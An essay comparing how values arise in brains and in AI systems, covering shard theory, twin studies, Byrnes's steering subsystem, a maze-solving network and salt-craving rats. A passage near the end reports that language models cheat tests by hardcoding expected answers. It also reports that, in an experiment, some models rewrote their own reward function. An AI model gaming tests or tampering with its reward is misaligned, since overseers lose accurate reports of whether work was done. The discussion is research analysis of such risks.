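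Experience still seems to supply much of the content. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, newborn macaques have no face regions, although newborn primates already prefer to look at face-like images. *Genetic influence is linked to cortical morphology in category-selective areas* cites evidence that cortex distinguishes faces from places by one month in macaques and by five or six months in human infants. But monkeys that grow up without seeing faces don't develop normal face regions. And people blind from birth have had years of touching faces, hearing voices and talking about animals.

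Genes might determine where a face region forms by specifying something much simpler than a concept of a face. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* modelled the brain's face and body areas using pictures without faces or bodies. Most of the modelled units still favoured the category missing from those pictures, possibly because the pictures contained circles or long curved shapes. The models can't show whether this preference for shapes was inborn, but they make it easier to see how inborn wiring and a rough bias could produce a face region in the same place in almost everyone, with experience adding the detail.

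### Whether genes can point to a concept

Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, drew a conclusion about values in 2022. He came to it through a problem in AI: a developer who wants a system to value trees cannot write code, before training, that finds the concept of a tree in the finished network. Turner thinks genes face the same problem with the brain. His argument has three premises:

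1. People learn the concept of death.
2. Learned concepts form at places in the brain that genes cannot predict.
3. Genes cannot build a circuit that detects a concept whose place they cannot predict.

So genes cannot directly attach fear to the concept of death. This argument depends on death being a learned concept, which is easy to accept because young children don't know about death. It holds even if parts of the cortex don't learn from scratch.

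Whether the second premise holds depends on the scale. Reading is too recent for evolution to have prepared a region for it, yet *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* describes a small region in the left fusiform gyrus that responds to strings of letters. It responds more strongly to Hebrew words in people who read Hebrew than in people who don't. Monkeys also develop regions for letters and numbers if they train on them intensively early in life, but not if they train late. So even a concept that no ancestor had can form in a roughly predictable place. Turner expected the concept of a person to lie somewhere quite different in people blind from birth, so that a fixed detector wouldn't work for them. The similar regions found in blind and sighted people are evidence against that.

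But a region is much larger than a concept. A connection from the letter region to a fear circuit would make people afraid of reading in general and couldn't single out one word. Death would be even harder to target, because some children lack the concept and adults understand it differently. It would be very surprising if the same individual neurons represented it in everyone, so the second premise still holds at the scale a precise connection would need.

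The third premise is weaker, because genes can use a simple cue that usually accompanies the concept. A newly hatched gosling tends to follow the first large moving thing it sees. This is usually its mother, so the gosling learns to recognise her even though no gene specifies what she looks like. Faces and voices may be similar cues for people. *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* (Leopold and Averbeck, 2022) describes the hypothalamus as a tutor and the telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum, as its student. Inborn drives and biases lead a young primate to look at faces and to play, and these experiences train circuits that gradually take control of behaviour. A baby drawn to a face and comforted by a voice could come to care about people in this way, without an inborn concept of a person.

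Some evidence suggests that the brain can detect such cues without the usual visual route. *Neural correlates of body and face perception* reports on a clinically blind patient with no working primary visual cortex on either side. Pictures of faces and bodies still activated the patient's amygdala. But the patient was an adult who had once been able to see, so earlier learning may have shaped the response.

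Nobody can sense death, but the body can detect pain and choking, and a child who learns that these can accompany dying may come to fear death. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks this is why Turner's argument gives little guidance about what evolution can achieve. Genes never have to locate a concept in a finished brain. Gene variants that build more cautious animals spread, however complicated the development of that caution is. Miller's example is the jumping spider, whose extra eyes help it spot predators behind it.

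Turner agrees that evolution made people wary of danger. He denies only that it did so with a circuit that fires if and only if someone thinks about death, and he is probably right about that. But his conclusion depends mostly on the word "directly". It limits how genes can produce a fear of death, and we can infer little from it about how strong or widespread the fear will be.

### What twin studies can show

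Miller also objects that people's values are substantially heritable, which he thinks is hard to square with a theory in which genes supply only crude rewards. Most of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If a trait correlates at r₁ between identical twins and r₂ between fraternal twins, the simplest model divides the differences between people into three shares:

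Genes = 2(r₁ − r₂)

Shared upbringing = 2r₂ − r₁

Everything else = 1 − r₁

The first share is the trait's heritability. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* gives figures for 423 identical and 408 fraternal pairs:

| Trait | r₁ | r₂ | Genes | Shared upbringing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
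| Reward dependence | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Harm avoidance | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Novelty seeking | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

Cooperativeness follows the formulas exactly. The other rows differ because the researchers fitted the model statistically and a share can't fall below zero. The estimates are also rough, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.57 for the heritability of cooperativeness. Miller cites a heritability of about 40% for political values and an average of 49% across 17,804 human traits.

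Heritability doesn't require an inborn concept, however. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of young adults, estimated the heritability of environmental concerns at 0.53 and of media use at 0.51. People have no inborn concept of social media, but genes could still affect how much they use it, for instance by making them more sociable or more easily bored.

Byrnes gives roughly this reply to the objection in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023). People inherit different reward circuits, and each person keeps learning which thoughts and actions those circuits favour. If two girls' parents treat a broken cup in the same way, but one girl finds disapproval painful and the other hardly notices it, the girls may grow up with different attitudes to lying, though neither inherited the concept of a lie. Differences in learning speed could have similar effects, as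 could differences in the body, since a small, weak person has more reason to fear aggressive people.

This also explains a pattern that Miller uses against shard theory. If genes only set up some rewards and experience shaped everything else, he argues, heritability should fall as children grow, but for many traits it rises. One study he cites found such a rise for helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven. On Byrnes's account, heritability should rise because people try out more friends, places and ideas as they get older, and keep those that suit their inherited rewards.

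Genetic data offer some support for the reply. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) compared people's values with a score that combines many gene variants associated with neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low mood. It used a standard circular model of values, in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. The association with the score rose and fell in a wave around the circle. An inherited emotional tendency that shifts many values at once could produce this pattern, though a correlation can't show how the genes have their effect.

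Byrnes says he doesn't know what kind of inborn reward could make defiant thoughts attractive to one child and not another, and that scientists don't either. His reply shows that values can be heritable even if concepts are learned, but it doesn't yet explain how any particular abstract value becomes heritable.

The twin figures have their own limits. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, stresses that heritability describes a trait in a particular population, time and place, not the trait itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* describes an unresolved gap: twin studies usually put heritability at 50% or more, but searches for the genes responsible usually account for only 10–20%. Heritability also measures only differences between people. If everyone feared death equally, the heritability of that fear would be zero, even if genes had specified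 it completely. Twin studies therefore cannot tell us whether the cortex contains inborn concepts.

### What would follow for values

If Byrnes is right, genes give a child rewards, cues and ways of learning, and experience supplies the concepts that most values are about. How a value generalizes then depends on which concept the reward became attached to. For example, a child might learn to avoid hurting anyone, or mainly to avoid seeing someone nearby in pain. Many adults may have some of both, since Milgram's participants were less likely to obey orders to shock someone the closer they were to that person. But his results don't settle this, because closeness may also have made it harder for participants to deny responsibility.

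The hypothesis would also make brains and AI systems more alike in one respect, since artificial networks usually start from random weights. Byrnes thinks the developers of a brain-like AI would face much the same problem as evolution did. They may want the system to act ethically, but the concept of ethical conduct will be somewhere in a vast, unlabelled learned structure, and early in training it may not exist at all. Evolution partly solved this problem with cues such as faces, which nearly every child sees. Developers would have to find cues that work as reliably in training.

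The hypothesis removes one obstacle to premise 3 of the main argument, that differences in learning affect values as well as skills. Values that people learn could depend on the learning rule in a way that ready-made values could not. The size of this effect is a separate question.

Much of this would still hold if the hypothesis were only partly true. If researchers found inborn cortical circuits for recognising people, relatives or injury, some basic social values might depend less on the learning rule, and people could share them despite very different upbringings. Promises, property and elections would still be learned concepts, and Turner's argument would still apply to them. It would also apply to the more demanding forms of honesty, because even a child born uneasy at angry faces would have to learn that a technically true answer can deceive.

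## Shard theory's account of how rewards become values

If genes supply mainly rewards and cues, some process has to turn these into lasting preferences for particular people, things and ways of acting. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed one in September 2022. They describe values as influences on choice that certain contexts trigger, and a shard as a set of these influences that grew out of similar rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, uses friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. After many such moments, the person has a friendship shard.

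Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain:

1. Most of the cortex starts with roughly random connections, as Byrnes also thinks.
2. The brain learns to predict its own sensory input, which gives it a world model without any need for reward.
3. The brain also learns by reinforcement. Simple circuits that genes specify issue rewards, and the brain strengthens the activity that led to them.

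None of these assumptions specifies a learning rule. The third requires only credit assignment, which means some way of identifying the activity responsible for a reward.

### From a taste of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. At first the baby has reflexes and otherwise moves more or less at random. Eventually it happens to grab a juice pouch and bring it to its mouth, and the sugar triggers a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the connections that were active just before the reward, including those that responded to the sight of the pouch and produced the grab, so the baby is more likely to grab a pouch the next time one is within reach. This behavior is little more than a learned reflex, and it isn't triggered when the pouch is out of sight.

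Actions that bring a pouch within reach, such as turning round or crawling, then start to lead to reward too. Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes the same process with a lollipop. If loud crying brings the lollipop close enough for the baby to grab it, the reward strengthens the crying as well as the grab, and the two become linked.

Meanwhile, prediction is improving the baby's world model, so the baby learns that there is juice in the kitchen even when nobody can see it. Once the juice shard responds to this knowledge, it can influence behaviour in a room without juice. Later, the child can imagine several courses of action and choose between them. Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for plans. The juice shard makes the child more likely to adopt a plan that the child expects to lead to juice, while a shard that grew out of parental approval may make the child less likely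 to raid the fridge. The bidding is a metaphor, and the theory doesn't specify how strong each bid is or how the brain combines them.

### Why the child wants juice and not reward

One might expect the child to end up wanting the reward itself, with juice as a mere means to it. Turner argues that this misunderstands what reward does. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning for artificial networks, each weight w changes after an action by

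Δw = η · R · ∂ log π(a|s) / ∂w

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and η is the step size. The derivative gives the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely in that situation. The reward only sets how far the weight moves. The formula doesn't require the network to represent R, let alone prefer it. The three-factor rule for synapses has the same form, with the broadcast signal M replacing R and the temporary mark replacing the derivative.

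When the baby tasted the sugar, the active parts of its brain were responding to a pouch, a hand and a mouth, so credit assignment strengthened activity related to juice. It could not strengthen thoughts about reward, because the baby had no concept of a reward signal.

People already have many other values when they learn that they have a reward centre, and they use those values to judge the idea of stimulating it directly. An adult who imagines life with an electrode in her brain foresees plenty of reward but no friends, work or juice. She can also foresee that the stimulation would make her want little else. Udell gives this as the reason most people avoid heroin although they know how rewarding it is. Rats lack this foresight, and when a lever lets them stimulate their own reward pathways, they press it until they are exhausted.

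People do sometimes pursue reward, and shard theory allows for this. Some people become addicted, and Turner concedes that most people, unless very hungry, would prefer the pleasure of pizza without the pizza to pizza without the pleasure. If someone buys a pizza while thinking about how good it will feel, credit assignment may strengthen that thought along with the others. Turner claims that reward does not automatically become the main thing a learner wants.

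Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning methods eventually maximize reward. The proofs assume that the learner tries every action in every situation often enough. Such a learner would discover that cocaine on the other side of the world is highly rewarding and would eventually set off to get it. Turner argues that no real agent explores like this, and that one that did would soon die. What an agent tries depends on what it already values, so early rewards can have a lasting influence on which rewards it receives later.

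Critics also argue that training selects for agents that get high reward. When a system trains on only one task, many things accompany success, and it could come to value any of them. As the tasks become more varied, fewer things other than reward accompany success in all of them. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care about fitness. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. This second reply is weaker for a system trained on a very wide range of tasks, because critics expect that only reward would accompany success in all of them. Turner's argument is also narrower than its slogan, "reward is not the optimization target". He had in mind methods like REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly. The argument does not cover systems that explicitly search for the plan with the highest predicted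 reward, and people also plan.

### Strangers and orders

If rewards create values in this way, a value should influence behaviour most in contexts like those where it was reinforced. A child's rewards for kindness mostly come from people in the same room, who stop crying, smile or say thank you. Someone whose kindness grew from these rewards should respond more to a man bleeding on the pavement than to a report of a famine abroad. Most people's behaviour fits this pattern, but it would also fit if evolution had made people care about those nearby, or if donors doubted that their money would reach the famine.

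People who give to distant strangers for decades without ever seeing one of them smile are harder to explain. Udell suggests that moral reflection is a negotiation among a person's shards, which seek a common rule that satisfies each shard in the situations that shard is about. Someone who cares about hurt neighbours and about fairness might settle on the rule "help whoever needs it most", which also covers the famine. But no shard constrains what the rule prescribes in other situations, so Udell regards its content there as undetermined. Two people who behave equally well at home could then adopt rules that diverge sharply in a situation neither has met. This would be a reason to share Wei Dai's worry about values far outside human experience.

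Milgram's experiments put two values in conflict: obedience, which adults reward in children, and reluctance to hurt people, which children learn mostly from faces and cries. Shard theory therefore leads one to expect Milgram's finding that obedience fell as the victim came closer and fell further when nobody gave an order. The theory might also explain why psychology students expected so little obedience, since reading about an experimenter probably triggers the habit of compliance less strongly than facing one.

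This explanation fits the results rather too easily, because if people had obeyed just as often with the victim beside them, a shard theorist could have said that the experimenter was the stronger trigger. To test the theory properly, researchers would find out how adults rewarded or punished each participant for disobeying as a child, predict who would refuse, and only then run the experiment.

The same complaint applies to the theory in general. It has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a brain or a network, so it is easy to invent a shard to explain any behaviour after the event. Turner replies that every shard must have grown from past reinforcement, so a value with no such history would count against the theory. That does exclude some explanations, but few people's reinforcement histories are known well enough to check. Udell writes that the attempt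 will probably not work out, and that it fails to explain why people get better with age at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long after the event. If fixed circuits beneath the cortex assign the credit, they should not do so more accurately as a person grows wiser.

### Instruction, self-image and ultimate values

People also acquire values without a long series of rewards. A man who has enjoyed meat for thirty years may give it up within a week of reading a book about slaughterhouses. Someone who thinks of herself as honest may feel bound to tell the truth on a tax form, even if nobody ever praised her for anything similar. Instruction and self-image connect situations that have little in common, so they should make values depend less on context than shard theory suggests.

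*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) takes this idea furthest. It describes human values as mainly linguistic concepts, which the cortex learns from language without reward. Reward then helps connect these concepts to behaviour. If so, a value such as honesty could apply in roughly the same cases as those where a person would use the word. The essay is speculative and warns that it is almost certainly wrong in many respects.

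Shard theorists can accept much of this. They already hold that shards attach to concepts in the world model, and a concept can cover far more than the situations in which the person was rewarded. Self-image could be a shard too, if adults rewarded the girl for being "an honest person". But accepting this makes the prediction about similar contexts less definite. A tax form resembles a broken cup only to someone who sees both as occasions for honesty, so predicting how widely a value will generalize requires knowing how the person classifies situations.

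A rival theory gives general rules a much larger role. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, arranges values in three levels. Basic values are experiences that feel good or bad from birth, such as food, pain and social esteem. Contextual values are things that predict basic values in a particular setting, such as a token that an animal can exchange for food. At the top are ultimate values, rules or goals that a person pursues everywhere. The brain chooses an ultimate value by asking which one would best secure basic values across all the situations it expects to meet:

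P(U | reward) ∝ P(U) · Σ P(C) · P(reward | C, V)

U is a candidate ultimate value and C a context. V is the contextual value, meaning what someone who holds U would do in C. The sum runs over all contexts. Rigoli illustrates the choice with Alexander the Great, who considers a life of conquest, philosophy or luxury. Each entry gives what Alexander would do and the probability that it would be rewarding:

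| Context | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | Charge the enemy: 0.9 | Flee: 0.2 | Flee: 0.2 |
| Palace | Motivate the nobles: 0.4 | Speak to philosophers: 0.4 | Drink: 0.6 |
| Public square | Parade: 0.9 | Speak to philosophers: 0.5 | Court women: 0.3 |

If Alexander starts with no preference and expects to spend equal time in each place, conquest gets a probability of 0.5 and the other two get 0.25 each. Rigoli gives conquest 0.7 in his own illustration. Either way, Alexander chooses conquest and pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding.

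Both theories hold that something people first pursue for its rewards becomes an end in itself, but they disagree about how much the resulting value depends on context. If Alexander were made of shards, he would charge on the battlefield and drink at home in his palace. In Rigoli's account, he spends the evening there motivating the nobles, and he would presumably do the same in a palace he had never seen. Milgram's results fit shard theory better, since a rule against hurting innocent people that operated in every context should not have depended so heavily on where the victim sat. Hermits, martyrs and lifelong donors fit Rigoli's account better. Rigoli accepts that most people are probably less committed to their ultimate values than Alexander was, and says the model can be extended to let the current context have some influence. People may differ in how far they have moved from context-dependent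 values to ultimate ones. Ultimate values would be more robust but not necessarily safer, because conquest can be one of them.

### A network that learned two goals

One of shard theory's predictions is easier to test in an artificial network than in a person, because researchers know everything the network was rewarded for. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised. They studied a network of 3.5 million weights that another group had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area in the top-right corner, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. A network could therefore succeed by heading for either the cheese or the corner.

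The researchers then put the cheese elsewhere and looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in many of the others it went to the corner instead. Three measures of distance predicted the network's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the path. If it were only weighing the effort of a detour, the number of steps should matter but the straight-line distance should not. The result is consistent with the idea that the sight of nearby cheese triggered a cheese-seeking shard.

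Mini and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activity that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these, activity peaked where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activity values by hand was often enough to send the network to a spot with no cheese, though spots far from its usual route to the corner were harder to reach. Moving the real cheese still worked better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network, which the researchers did not find, must also have steered it toward the cheese.

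The experiment shows that training by gradients can produce several goals in one network, and that context helps determine which one the network pursues. But the network is tiny by current standards and has nothing like a child's world model or ability to plan. The experiment also doesn't test whether agents come to want reward, because a network that sees only a picture of a maze cannot represent its reward signal. And since cheese and corner always went together in training, a learner that works quite differently might have confused them too.

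### From children to AI systems

The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced an interview with Pope by describing shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. The inference from people to AI can be set out in three premises:

1. In people, crude rewards and general-purpose learning produce values that are about things in the world.
2. Reinforcement learning in artificial networks also combines crude rewards with general-purpose learning.
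3. Any competent method of credit assignment will strengthen much the same activity, given the same experiences and rewards.

If all three premises are true, artificial networks should acquire values by a similar process, and the precise learning rule should matter little. This inference depends on the third premise, because the first two alone are compatible with networks that acquire quite different values from the same rewards.

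REINFORCE and the three-factor rule share a form, which gives the third premise some support. But the brain's credit assignment may be much cruder than backpropagation's. Udell guesses that it might strengthen whatever activity in the last 30 seconds differed from the activity just before. This would reinforce much activity unrelated to the reward, so he expects a young learner to pick up many stand-ins for the real goal. Backpropagation is more selective about which weights it changes, but it is no better than the brain at identifying which actions caused the reward. The two may therefore make some of the same mistakes, such as confusing the cheese with the corner. They could still differ in how many irrelevant features become attached to a value. Shard theory doesn't estimate that difference, so it can't establish that the learning rule is unimportant.

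Even if the third premise is true, language models learn in a different order from children. A child values juice and friends years before hearing about the brain's reward system, whereas a language model reads about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, during pretraining, before reinforcement learning. Turner withdrew one of his earlier arguments for this reason in 2025. He had argued that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, which isn't true of a language model. He now considers reward-seeking AI more likely than he did in 2022.

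Turner still doubts that ordinary reinforcement learning will make models want reward for its own sake without special encouragement. Language models often cheat, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers to a test instead of solving the problem. Turner does not count this as wanting reward itself, since the model may only have learned that passing tests is the goal. He points to an Anthropic experiment in which models trained on progressively worse forms of cheating rewrote their own reward function in far fewer than 1% of trials. His prediction would fail if an ordinarily trained model chose a higher reward signal over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, in many kinds of task, and tried to influence the signal itself. Behaviour short of that is hard to interpret. For example, a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward"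 loosely to mean doing well.

Shard theory also leaves unclear how the human brain detects social rewards, which produce the values that people most want AI systems to share. A simple circuit can easily detect sugar on the tongue. A circuit fixed by genes might recognise the smile in CHAI's example, but it can't identify the person's friends, and it would need to exclude sarcastic smiles. Drawing on the learned world model might solve this problem, but shard theorists disagree about whether the reward circuits can do so. Rigoli avoids the problem by listing social esteem, bonding and the sight of another person's pain among the basic values, without explaining how the brain detects them.

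A shard theorist can say that the theory is about what happens after a reward arrives, wherever it comes from, which is a reasonable scope for a theory of learning. But developers who hope to repeat the process in a machine have to choose the rewards themselves, and they can't learn from the juice example which rewards made people care about one another.

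## Innate reward circuits in brains and values stored in shared weights in AI

Shard theory leaves open how reward circuits fixed by genes could respond to learned concepts such as a friend, and Byrnes has proposed an answer. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, the regions he thinks learn from scratch, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem builds the world model and makes plans. The steering subsystem runs inborn reflexes and, throughout life, sends the rewards and other signals that the learning subsystem learns from. A language model in use has no such source of reward, which may be a reason to expect its values to generalize differently from a person's.

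### How a fixed circuit could respond to a learned concept

The steering subsystem has some senses of its own. Asterisk's example is the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. The steering subsystem also rewards many intermediate things, such as warmth, play and exploration, because a reward for surviving or having offspring would come too late to teach a young animal anything.

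Simple senses can't explain why a scientist feels ashamed when she makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires. "Admired colleague" is a learned concept, and genes can't predict which neurons will represent it. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one thing that the steering subsystem is about to do, such as produce goosebumps or tears. In the simplest predictor of this kind, the prediction p is a weighted sum of the inputs x, and each weight changes after the event by

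Δwᵢ = η · (s − p) · xᵢ

Here s is what the steering subsystem actually did, and η is the step size. Inputs that help predict s keep their influence, and the others lose it. Genes only have to supply s, because learning finds the neurons that predict it. This would avoid much of the problem Turner described.

Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as when a baby is tickled or plays peekaboo. In his account, a learned predictor called a Thought Assessor comes to predict the same reaction in more abstract situations as the child grows, so that an adult laughs at a joke about an awkward dinner. Researchers have located circuits of this sort in experiments with tickled rats, but not the predictors that would connect them to jokes.

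In other animals, reward signals can be varied and can depend on learning. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which signals to its own compartments of the fly's centre for learned associations. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches an older bird's song that the young bird has memorised. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The songbird's brain thus computes a reward from a learned memory and a social setting, as Byrnes's theory requires of people. Whether the human brain does this with Thought Assessors is unknown, and Asterisk concedes that neither the anatomy nor the algorithm is fully worked out.

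### Where the brain has the most kinds of neuron

If genes specify the steering circuits in detail, those circuits should contain many kinds of neuron, because genes can direct a connection to a particular cell only if that cell differs chemically from others. A region that learns from scratch could work with fewer kinds, repeated many times.

Two large atlases of the mouse brain allow a rough check. For the first, described in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023), Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues measured gene activity in almost 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice. They kept dividing the cells into groups as long as at least three marker genes separated each group from the next. This gave 4,998 groups, 97% of them neurons. They then located the groups in brain slices and counted how many were needed to account for 95% of the mapped positions in each structure.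 The midbrain needed the most, followed by the hypothalamus, the pons and the medulla. The midbrain, pons and medulla make up the brainstem, so the top four structures closely match Byrnes's steering subsystem.

In the second atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sorted about four million cells into 5,322 groups. They also found more types of neuron in the lower part of the brain, but the types in the upper part differed more from one another. Which part is more diverse therefore depends on whether "diverse" refers to the number of types or to how much they differ. Hongkui Zeng, one of the researchers, suggested to GeekWire that the lower regions are older and mainly handle survival functions such as feeding and reproduction, so evolution has constrained them more tightly.

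There is a hint of the same pattern in people. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* cites an atlas of the adult human brain in which an unusually varied population, known as "splatter neurons", was most abundant in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain, and least abundant in the cortex, striatum and the rest of the telencephalon.

This evidence fits the two-subsystem picture but isn't a strong test of it, because the brainstem also controls breathing, heartbeat and posture, and might need many kinds of neuron for those jobs even if it had nothing to do with reward. We also can't tell from gene activity in an adult brain which connections existed before the animal learned anything.

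### Rats that craved a taste they had always hated

A better test would change an animal's bodily needs and observe its preferences before it could learn anything new. Robinson and Berridge (2013) did this with 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. A tube delivered liquid into each rat's mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, the rat then received a squirt of 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

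After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that together create a strong need for sodium, a state the animals had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers again, at first without any liquid, so the rats could not discover by tasting it that salt now tasted good.

| Lever | What followed it in training | Response before the injections | Response after the injections |
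|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 9% salt solution | Turned away and retreated | Approached, sniffed and nibbled it |
| Sugar | 17% sugar solution | Approached and nibbled it | No reliable change |
| Control | Nothing | Almost never approached | Almost never approached |

The change was already present when the salt lever first appeared. Over 80% of the rats also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues at the lever, as rats do when something tastes pleasant. When the researchers delivered the salt later that day, these signs of pleasure were 40 times as frequent as before. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats had partly returned to avoiding the lever, though they hadn't tasted the strong solution since.

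Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, distinguish two ways of learning values. A model-free learner stores a running estimate of how good each thing has been. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of the world to work out how good things will be. In the simplest model-free rule, the stored value V of the lever changes after each reward r by

ΔV = α · (r − V)

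where α is the speed of learning. Every r that followed the salt lever was unpleasant, so V was negative, and this learner would have avoided the lever until it had tasted salt in its new state. Ordinary model-based learning doesn't help much either if the animal's model of salt contains only the memory that salt is horrible.

Robinson and Berridge use a formula in which the state of the body enters when the animal meets the cue:

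Ṽ = r + log κ + γV′

Here r is the value learned in the past, κ reflects the animal's current state, and γV′ is the discounted value of what comes next. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and log κ is zero, so the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value were −2 and a need for sodium raised log κ to 4, the lever's value would rise to +2, ignoring γV′. But κ has to be specific to salt, because if it applied to everything, the control lever, with a learned value near zero, should have become attractive too.

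The rats therefore needed to remember that the lever meant saltiness, not just something unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the animals had stored the sensation separately from its past value. The reward signal can then change while the knowledge stays the same. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that rats' dopamine neurons reversed their response to salt. When the animals had enough sodium, tasting salt pushed the neurons' activity below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks in activity higher than those for sugar.

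In Byrnes's account, a Thought Assessor predicts salt whenever the lever appears, whether or not the body needs it. An inborn rule in the steering subsystem then rewards the expectation of salt if the body is short of it. The resulting craving is hard for shard theory to explain, because the salt lever had never led to a reward. A shard theorist could reply that a craving that comes and goes with the body's sodium level is too fleeting to be a value. Another possible reply is that the reward may arrive as soon as the rat thinks of salt, so reinforcement begins before the rat reaches the lever.

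### How far the inborn correction reaches

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) describes an older experiment that seems to contradict the salt result. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine let hungry rats press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain. The others behaved as if they didn't know that sugar water relieves thirst.

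Byrnes thinks timing largely explains the difference. In one experiment, the salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as soon as it withdrew. In the other, the rat had to press the lever, walk to a tray, open a flap and drink. He proposes that predictions of bodily events such as a taste fade within seconds or after a few steps, whereas the general sense that a plan is good can extend over months. For example, a man may be motivated to spell-check a job application because the woman he loves wants him to find work, even though his heart isn't racing as he does it.

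Another of Dickinson and Balleine's results supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it eagerly when they were full, but then didn't open the flap to get the food. The lever's learned value still made them press, and their lack of hunger mattered only once food was close.

If people work the same way, inborn circuits can directly revalue what is about to happen but affect the value of distant consequences much less. Whether to keep a promise or declare some income usually depends on consequences far more than eight seconds away. For such choices, a person would have to rely mostly on values learned earlier, even though the inborn circuits are still active as a separate source of reward.

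None of this requires a biological brain. Byrnes wrote in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* that he didn't think any standard machine-learning algorithm could do what the rats did. He has since withdrawn that essay in favour of the newer one, and even the older one allowed an exception for a system that can use its true reward function to evaluate imagined outcomes. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models how taste and sodium need interact more simply, by giving a standard reinforcement learner a measure of how far the body is from balance.

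Byrnes also presented the rats as an encouraging case for AI developers, since evolution had apparently installed a goal before the animal ever needed it. A commenter on the same essay objected that this goal was not genetic fitness, which the rats have no concept of. The experiment is reason to hope that a designer can build in a specific drive in advance, but not that the learner will adopt the purpose the drive was meant to serve.

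### Knowledge and character in the same weights

A language model has no comparable division. The weights that let it recognise a false statement also determine whether it will make one. During post-training, developers often use a second network, called a reward model, to score the answers, and this resembles a small steering subsystem. But the reward model normally plays no part once the language model is in use. If a trained habit then turns out to be harmful in new circumstances, no reward signal revalues it, and the model can respond only by using its existing weights and the text in its context.

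Adding a sentence to a prompt can reverse a model's behaviour at once without changing its weights, much as the injections reversed the rats' behaviour without further training on the lever. But the rats' craving for salt came from a circuit that their experience with the lever had not altered, while the model's response to the new sentence comes from the same weights that training adjusted.

Sharing weights doesn't make character traits impossible to find. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, can extract what they call a persona vector. They collect a model's internal activity while it shows a trait, such as flattery, and while it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other:

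v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

Adding a multiple of v to the network's activity while the model is writing makes flattery more likely, and subtracting it makes flattery less likely. So a trait can correspond to a fairly simple direction in the activity, even though nobody chose that direction. Researchers can also use the direction to monitor whether further training is changing the trait.

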